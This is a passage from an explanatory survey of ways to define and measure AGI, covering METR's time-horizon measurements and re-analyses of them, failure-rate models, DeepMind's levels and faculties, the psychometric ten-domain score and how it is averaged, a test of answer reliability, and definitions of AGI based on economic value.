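| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time measured from 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that figure still relied on the old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured from 2023, and from 109 to 89 when measured from 2024. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the shorter doubling times depend partly on which tasks happened to pass its quality checks.

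A few months later the new suite was also too easy. METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails in order to locate the point where success drops to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought that was much too conservative. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

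METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Growth has therefore continued at a pace similar to the one METR measured on the earlier suite. However, the task lengths are less reliable than before, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Even in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

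The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised and welcomed the attempt to test such work. There are too few of these tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them. METR's Matt Putz said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

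### How a time horizon differs from t-AGI

It is tempting to read a horizon of one working week as "40-hour AGI". The two tests differ in nearly every condition except the unit:

| Condition | t-AGI | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Most cognitive tasks | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Success | Better work than most experts do in time t | Reaching a pass mark |
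| Reliability | No stated rate | 50% of attempts, or 80% |
| Humans | Experts at the task | Skilled professionals who are new to the project |
| Scoring | Any fair comparison of quality | Mostly automatic, against a clear target |

The choice of tasks probably matters most. METR's horizons for computer use are far below those for software, and horizons for physical work can be just as far below. Thomas Kwa, the 2025 study's lead author, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes, whereas the same model's horizon on METR's first suite was about 2 hours. Making coffee isn't a cognitive task, so it wouldn't count against t-AGI, but it shows how little can be learned about other work from a software horizon. In some kinds of work, length is hardly related to difficulty. For example, METR found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success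 on tasks that involve understanding videos.

METR's human testers often failed too, so the 50% success rate may be less generous to the AI than it looks. In its 2025 study, METR collected about 460 human attempts at the tasks of a minute or more that make up most of the suite. It kept 286 as successful after removing failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. METR used only the successful attempts to calculate a task's length. In a t-AGI contest, however, an expert who ran out of time would hand in poor work and probably lose. An agent that succeeds half the time might therefore beat a larger share of experts than its horizon suggests, at least on tasks where many experts fail.

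Timing tasks with people who don't know the project makes an AI's horizon look longer. When METR's contractors fixed issues in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A fix that takes a maintainer one hour could therefore count as a task of 5 to 18 hours. An AI with a 10-hour horizon might replace a new freelancer for a day but a maintainer for only about an hour.

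Automatic scoring also helps the AI, because it requires tasks with clear goals. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation is novel, whether a resource can run out and whether the work requires coordination in real time. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After accounting for task length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. The suite contained no tasks as messy as a research paper, so it is unknown whether the same effect holds for them. However, success rates on the messier tasks rose over time about as fast as on the cleaner ones.

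### The limits that Kwa lists

Kwa thinks that many people overstate both the precision of time horizons and what follows from them, and he sets out their limits in a note that METR (2026) published in January. A 5-hour horizon refers to 5 hours of human labour. The most common mistake is to think that an AI with that horizon works for 5 hours on its own, when AI agents are usually much faster than humans at the tasks they complete.

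His example of imprecision is Claude Opus 4.5, whose original estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. It therefore makes little sense to care whether a new model beats the previous best by 10% or 20%, although people announce such records.

The results also depend on whose times METR used and how it averaged them. The best engineers at AI companies would be faster than METR's testers, and using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make tasks about 25% longer. Developers can train a model on anything that a program can grade, so a test made of such tasks tends to overstate what models can do. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time,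 many of them cybersecurity or machine-learning problems. A developer who trained a model for those could raise its horizon noticeably if the model solved one or two more.

Kwa also warns against treating the 80% horizon as a separate measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β. If a model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same at the rest, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter and the model's 80% horizon can fall. The current data can't support a 99% horizon, which would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, nearly all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to report every model's 99% horizon as zero.

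That gap matters to anyone who wants to use horizons to decide what to delegate. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, either because mistakes do a lot of harm or because checking for them takes a lot of work. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the remaining human work. Even if an AI needs help half as often, each failure will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to resolve.

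Kwa doubts that a time horizon of months or years has a settled meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human projects involve other people. A 3-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a 3-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. The original suite can't settle which, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person. Ngo's 1-month and 1-year examples, such as founding a startup or supervising a large project, do involve such interaction.

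He still stands by the long-run rate of growth. Horizons have risen from seconds to hours, so whether GPT-2's was half a second or three seconds hardly affects that rate. He also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that, because METR timed people on few of the long tasks, a consistent error in the estimates for the rest could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025.

### Two re-analyses

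METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a curve that could bend to fit the data. They fitted each version on some groups of tasks and used it to predict results on the rest, and the flexible curve predicted better.

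The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in this range that took people longer were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. This mostly affects GPT-4-era models, whose horizons fell in or near the flat region. For the strongest models, the straight and flexible versions nearly coincide.

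Nguyen and Fithian also gave each system an ability score on an abstract scale with no unit of time. After they stretched and shifted that scale to fit the chart, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the time horizons from their own improved method did. They suggest that METR may inadvertently be measuring this general ability. If so, the steady rise on the chart is real, but "minutes" is a somewhat misleading label for it. They also see no reason to expect the roughly straight relationship to continue for longer tasks. There could be another flat stretch between a day and a month, in which case horizons would rise sharply with little change in ability. A steep stretch would have the opposite effect.

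The other re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carries the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it is based on two or three people's times or on a guess. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons changed much more. If the testers as a group were as far from typical as individual testers are from one another, all the horizons would be too high, or all too low, by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, because a person who gives up after three hours is evidence that the task takes longer than three hours.

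This supports Kwa's confidence in the trend, with two qualifications. ErnestScribbler changed the human times but not the tasks, and a change of tasks shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. He also couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, METR underestimated the length of the hard tasks relative to the easy ones, and the true horizon has been growing faster than METR estimated.

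### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

None of this explains why longer tasks are harder for AI. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to maths puzzles, points out that the shape of METR's curve is chosen only for convenience. The curve doesn't describe how a model's reasoning fails.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple mechanism. Suppose that for every minute of work a task would take a human, the agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Then its chance of getting through the whole task halves with every fixed increase in length, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in every half-life:

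*p = 2^(−t/h)*

The 50% horizon h is the half-life. An agent with a 1-hour horizon would succeed at 25% of 2-hour tasks and 6% of 4-hour tasks. Given h, the model also determines every other horizon. Solving 0.8 = 2^(−t/h) gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. This would be useful if true, since nobody can measure 99% horizons directly.

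The 80% horizons offer a quick check. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the 2025 study, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes both numbers for GPT-5 from METR's report on the model.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |

Ord's model is fairly close for Claude and far off for GPT-5. Across all the AI models in the 2025 study, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, so agents fail at short tasks more often than they would at a constant failure rate. This isn't a very strong test, because both of METR's horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has a different shape from Ord's.

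Repeated runs of the same task are a better test. If mistakes happen at random, an agent should succeed on some runs and fail on others when a task's length is near its horizon. Ord's formula gives GPT-5 a success rate of 63% on 90-minute tasks and 40% on 3-hour tasks. With six runs per task, all six should then have the same result on at most 7% of tasks in this range. But METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian see the same pattern across all 26 systems. An AI's repeated runs at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right success rates.

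The idea can survive in a weaker form, in which each task has its own constant failure rate. Write λ for that rate and suppose that it varies between tasks, with low rates common and high rates rare (an exponential distribution with mean 1/h). The average success rate on tasks of length t is then

*∫ e^(−λt) · h e^(−hλ) dλ = h / (h + t)*

with the integral running over all positive λ. This is exactly METR's curve with β = 1, and the two horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a β of 1.01. So random mistakes at rates that differ between tasks would produce the curve METR fits, including the lower 80% horizon. But they still don't produce enough agreement between runs. On tasks as long as the horizon, this version makes every success rate from 0 to 100% equally common, and six runs would then all agree on 2 in 7 tasks, or 29%. For GPT-5 the figure was about two-thirds.

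The missing factor seems to be that some tasks contain a step the model can't do. If every extra minute of work brings a fixed chance of such a step, average success still falls with length as Ord proposed, but an agent would always pass or always fail a given task. GPT-5's results varied on a third of tasks, so ordinary slips matter too. Running an agent again can fix a slip, but it doesn't help when the agent lacks a skill the task requires.

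Ord's model also treats every mistake as final. The transcripts from 2025 suggest that much of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 came from the models noticing a mistake and trying something else. An agent that recovers from most of its mistakes can have a long horizon even if it makes as many as before.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

METR's tasks are stand-ins for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how agents did on tasks that the company's researchers gave them. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference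 code, the software that runs a finished model.

If success falls with length, the agents' 46% success rate on these tasks puts their 50% horizon on OpenAI's work below four hours. On METR's suite, their 50% horizon was about a working week, at least ten times as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success. In Faisal's summary of his figures, the horizon on internal work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours. METR didn't measure those longer horizons, so Naam's comparison uses estimates converted from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability.

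Part of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR found that newcomers to a project take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's two to four hours refer to researchers who know the project, a 3-hour task would therefore take 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale. A working week lies within that range, so the two results might be consistent at the 50% level. Familiarity with the project can't explain the whole gap, since it wouldn't by itself make agents three times as successful at watching training runs as at writing inference code. Real tasks are also messier, and researchers may either keep the easiest ones or give them to agents.

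A test at Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the institute's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes a task length but no success rate, so an agent that finished one such task in five would arguably qualify, as would one that finished nearly all of them, though only the second could take over an intern's work.

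## Definitions by breadth of ability

A time horizon of a working week on METR's tasks measures an agent's ability to do software work, but is little evidence of whether the agent can follow a film or remember what a colleague told it yesterday. Some definitions of AGI therefore cover a range of abilities and set a human standard for each.

### DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort AI systems by performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with humans, and by generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. This gives a grid with five levels of AI:

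| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
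| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate English speakers. A general system reaches a level if it meets the standard on most cognitive tasks. Competent AGI is therefore close to Ngo's t-AGI without the time limit. The grid also accommodates different views on whether AGI exists. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks it arrived with the first language models, is describing Emerging AGI, while many older definitions come closest to Competent AGI.

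Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

- What a system can do matters, and how it does it doesn't. AGI need not be conscious or think like a human.
- A definition needs both generality and performance.
- The tasks are cognitive and metacognitive, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities add to generality, but AGI doesn't require them.
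- Potential is enough. A system counts even if the law keeps it out of use.
- Tests should resemble things that people value doing, even if these are harder to grade.
- A series of levels is more useful than a single finish line.

A system can qualify as t-AGI even if it fails every task that involves learning. Making the ability to learn a prerequisite excludes such a system.

The grid can't yet be used as a test because nobody has specified its tasks. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark and hesitate to name the share of tasks that a system must pass. They write that a majority is enough for practical purposes, but also that the required share will probably be very high, though below 100%. A system that passes 70% of the tasks would meet the first standard but probably not the second. Showing that a system falls short is easier, because a tester only needs to find things that people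 can typically do and the system can't.

### From levels to faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general ability into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and suppressing a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

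A tester would give the system and a large sample of people the same tasks, many for each faculty, with the same instructions and tools. The result is a profile of ten percentiles. For example, a system might do better than 95% of the sample at reasoning and 30% at learning. A score below the median on any faculty would count as a significant weakness.

The sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, chosen to represent the population. This makes specialist knowledge a much easier test than it was in 2023 under *Levels of AGI*, which would have compared a system's knowledge of law with that of lawyers. Lawyers are well under 1% of adults in most countries, so a system could beat 99% of this sample on law and still know less than a typical lawyer.

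Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems. They think existing benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and they are working with academics on private tests to fill these gaps.

They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They concede that a model then seems more intelligent in a better harness, as a person might with a calculator. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, rose from 62.7% to 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. Tools can also change what a task measures. For example, a question about a historical date tests search rather than memory if the system looks up the answer online.

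### The psychometric definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each, and it scores real models numerically. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes this as building on DeepMind's levels by replacing a vague "wide range" of tasks with a list of ten abilities.

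The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists give many tests to many people and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who can repeat long strings of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, both tests probably draw on the same ability. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of abilities that would explain the correlations. After a century of this work, the theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning or visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six that are physical or sensory.

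Each of their ten domains is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI:

| Domain | What a grader checks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving problems of an unfamiliar kind | 0 | 7 |
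| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and videos | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
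| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's points are split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to a hidden rule. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 in this domain, losing 2 points for induction and 1 for adapting to a hidden rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition less likely to become outdated, but two careful graders can give the same model different total scores.

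The zeros for memory storage are the most striking result. A typical memory task is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed the model the day before. Developers get around the weakness by giving the model a very long text at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because developers use a strong ability to make up for a missing one. They expect this workaround to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

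These scores are now old. In August 2026 the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several generations of models had appeared since. A November 2026 paper on human-AI coevolution still used the published figures for its frontier model. AGI Society found in September that nobody had directly evaluated GPT-6 Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. It is therefore unclear how far above 57 the best current system would score.

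### Adding up an uneven profile

A total of 57 comes from adding the domain scores, which is the same as averaging their percentages. Other ways of combining them give very different results. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, three options are:

- the mean, *(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10*
- the geometric mean, *(s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)*
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the ten.

Suppose system A scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in memory storage, while system B scores 75% in all ten. A's mean is (9 × 90 + 10)/10 = 82%, and its geometric mean is 90^0.9 × 10^0.1 = 72%.

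| System | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 72% | 10% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |

With a pass mark of 75%, B passes on all three measures, while A passes only on the mean. The same improvement can also change the measures by different amounts. Raising A's memory storage score from 10% to 20% would increase its mean by 1 point and its geometric mean by 5, which would put A ahead of B on both.

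Using the mean score rather than the minimum assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues use the mean, but they also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which is a reason not to average. They accept part of this objection, warning that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

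The choice of averaging formula makes no difference at the definition's own pass mark of 100%, because the mean of ten scores is 100% only if every score is 100%, and then the geometric mean and the minimum are 100% too. The formula matters when people interpret lower totals, as *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) does when it describes AI as already halfway to AGI. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, forecasts when a system will reach 95%. That threshold is still strict, because a system that scores below 50% in any domain can't have a mean of 95%. A pass mark of 90% would admit a system with complete amnesia if it scored 100% in the other nine domains.

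Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to combine many formulas in one score. The generalised mean

*Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)*

is the ordinary mean when p = 1, and as p falls it gives more weight to weak domains. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-5 then falls from 58% (a slightly different total from the published 57%) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

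A single zero makes Mₚ zero whenever p is negative, which is half of Fourati's range, so GPT-5's zero for memory meant it could not have scored much more than half its mean. Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16%, but this result depends heavily on the number chosen. With the published scores, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives 15%, while replacing it with 1% gives 39%, even though a grader with a handful of tasks could not tell these two levels of memory apart.

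Fourati also applies the geometric mean within each domain. This lowers GPT-5's hearing score from 60% to nearly 0%, because the model scored zero on phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement, despite full marks for recognising speech. That seems too strict, since a person with no sense of rhythm can still hold a conversation.

Other critics object to the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a score of 90% on speed adds 9 points to the total even if the system can't retain anything new, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability, so a system with perfect cognitive ability but no body would get only 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors", but they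 agree that other weights could be reasonable.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A system can have an ability and still use it unreliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The exam has 136 original questions and three close variants of each, 544 in total, and every model answered each question six times.

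The usual score is the share of correct answers. The strict score is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of a family's four questions four times. If c of the six recorded answers to a question are correct, the chance that four drawn at random from the six are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. This chance is 1 for six correct answers, 5/15 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The family's score is the product of the values for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 cuts it from 100% to 33%.

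| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

All of these models would almost certainly get at least one of the 16 answers right in any family, so they nearly tie if the test is whether a model can ever do this kind of task. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any mistake had only one question that caused mistakes, so a small change to a picture or a sentence was often enough to make a model fail when it answered the other three questions correctly.

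Reliability matters for breadth because real work combines abilities. A system that succeeds 98% of the time at each of ten abilities would complete a job that needs all ten in turn without a mistake only 82% of the time. Yet none of the three breadth definitions sets a success rate. Burnell and colleagues treat differences between repeated runs as uncertainty in the score, which hides the difference between a system that is always mediocre and one that is usually excellent but sometimes fails badly. Hendrycks and colleagues give 4 points for not inventing facts, but they don't require consistency elsewhere.

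The best models may already be more consistent than a typical person on the exam's questions. Four people tried each of the original questions, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. If the variants are equally hard and mistakes are independent, one person trying each question once would get all four in a family right 68% of the time. The best model got all 16 of its answers for a family right 92% of the time. The selection of questions also favoured humans. Kelly and colleagues kept only families whose original question at least three of the four people had solved, and only questions that some AI model had failed. The 68% is a rough estimate, because they didn't test people on the variants or on repeated tries.

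### Objections to breadth definitions

Both lists of abilities come from research on humans, and machines' abilities may be structured differently. As with the bar exam, a machine may pass questions that people find hard and still fail ones they find easy. Kelly and colleagues found that humans did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical ones, whereas the models got 98% of the mathematical questions right and 83% of the visual ones. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

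Hendrycks and colleagues base their list on human abilities because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues call their own list a starting point. They expect that some human faculties may not matter for machines and that machines will have others, such as perceiving through lidar. These are good reasons to begin with human abilities, but they don't show that a short human test of an ability will also measure it in a machine. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers need to check whether psychological tests do so before using them on AI.

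Developers can also train for the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or using similar new ones, while Burnell and colleagues want private tests and an independent auditor. Both measures stop a model from reciting memorised answers, but they are less effective against training on similar tasks. For example, one of the tasks for adaptation is the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which a person must infer a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". A developer could generate a million similar puzzles without seeing the private ones.

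Morris and colleagues would keep adding new kinds of task, which makes practicing for the test less useful but also makes scores from different years harder to compare. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, credits the psychometric definition with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that a developer can't drop the domains where its system scored poorly. The audit also finds it unclear whether a system passes if it shows an ability only when someone prompts it.

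The last objection is that most humans would fail a test that requires success in every domain. DeepMind's profile covers ten faculties, and half of the sample is above the median on any one of them. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten, but people who do well on one tend to do well on others. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, the share would be exactly 1 in 11. A system that beats the median on all ten would then be more evenly capable than about nine in ten people, although it may not beat any of them at what they do best.

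Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested abilities, not everyone with a degree. Morris and colleagues instead doubt that AGI should have to pass every task, because individual humans are generally intelligent despite their uneven abilities. Another option is to set a low floor, such as requiring a system to exceed the 5th percentile on each faculty. About 60% of people would pass if the ten faculties were independent (0.95¹⁰), and more would pass if they were positively correlated, but a system that couldn't form new memories would still fail.

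### Time, compute and copies

The frameworks say little about the resources a system may use:

| Framework | Time | Compute | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | No limit | No limit | Not mentioned |
| DeepMind's faculties | Response speed measured separately | No limit | No limit on calls to other AI systems |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Speed worth 10 points of 100 | No limit | Not mentioned |
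| *Humanity's First Exam* | No limit | Effort setting and reasoning tokens reported | One model, without tools |

*Levels of AGI* requires only the potential to perform a task, so an answer that took a month and cost a million dollars would apparently count. Burnell and colleagues exclude speed from the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want testers to measure it, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that needs six hours.

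Hendrycks and colleagues include speed in the total score, which creates a conflict with other abilities. A model that reasons for longer may solve more problems but lose points for slowness. They graded GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode and noted that its "thinking" mode often takes a long time. A grader who tested mathematics in a slow mode and reaction time in a fast one could produce a profile that the model achieves in no single mode.

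*Humanity's First Exam* shows how much the effort setting can matter. Gemini 4 Carbon got every answer right in 55.1% of the mathematical and algorithmic families at low effort and 97.5% at high effort. For vision, the figures were 66.8% and 69.9%. But Gemini 4 Neon did as well overall with an average of 787 reasoning tokens per answer as with 9,852. A breadth score without a compute budget could therefore understate one model's ability and greatly overstate the compute another needs.

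The use of multiple copies of a model is easiest to overlook when a whole system is tested. If a harness sends each question to a hundred copies and returns the best answer, Burnell and colleagues' approach would count the result as one system's ability and compare it with the results of people who each worked alone.

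## Definitions by economic value

Several definitions of AGI test a system on paid work and leave out mental faculties. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and start helping, typically once the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would require judging how close the rival was, but the charter doesn't specify how to measure work or how much the system may cost to run.

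OpenAI's leaders have since moved away from definitions. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but doesn't define AGI. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Altman has also called the term "irrelevant marketing".

### Tasks, jobs and economic activity

Katja Grace and colleagues, who have run surveys of AI researchers since 2016, set a much higher standard. They say high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask respondents to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an inherent advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. They ask separately about the full automation of labour, when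 machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents expect this decades later than high-level machine intelligence, although the two should arrive at about the same time because occupations consist of tasks.

The foundation Open Philanthropy held an essay contest in 2023 that used a definition of AGI between the charter's and the surveys'. Developers must be able to train AI quickly and affordably to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for about what a human would cost, or less. One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), interprets this strictly. It requires that the systems already be in large-scale use, cost less than $25 per equivalent hour of human work, and have cheap, capable robot bodies. The contest's definition mentions neither robots nor deployment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders infer the deployment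 requirement from the organisers' interest in threats to humanity's survival, some of which would arise only if AI did ordinary work on a large scale.

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman requires AGI to be a cost-effective replacement for humans in over 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. He chose this level because it is roughly where he expects world-changing effects to begin.

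| Definition | Unit | Share | Cost | Physical work | New jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Work | Most | No limit | Not excluded | Not mentioned |
| Surveys, machine intelligence | Tasks | All | Below human cost | Not excluded | Not mentioned |
| Surveys, full automation | Occupations | All | Below human cost | Not excluded | Not mentioned |
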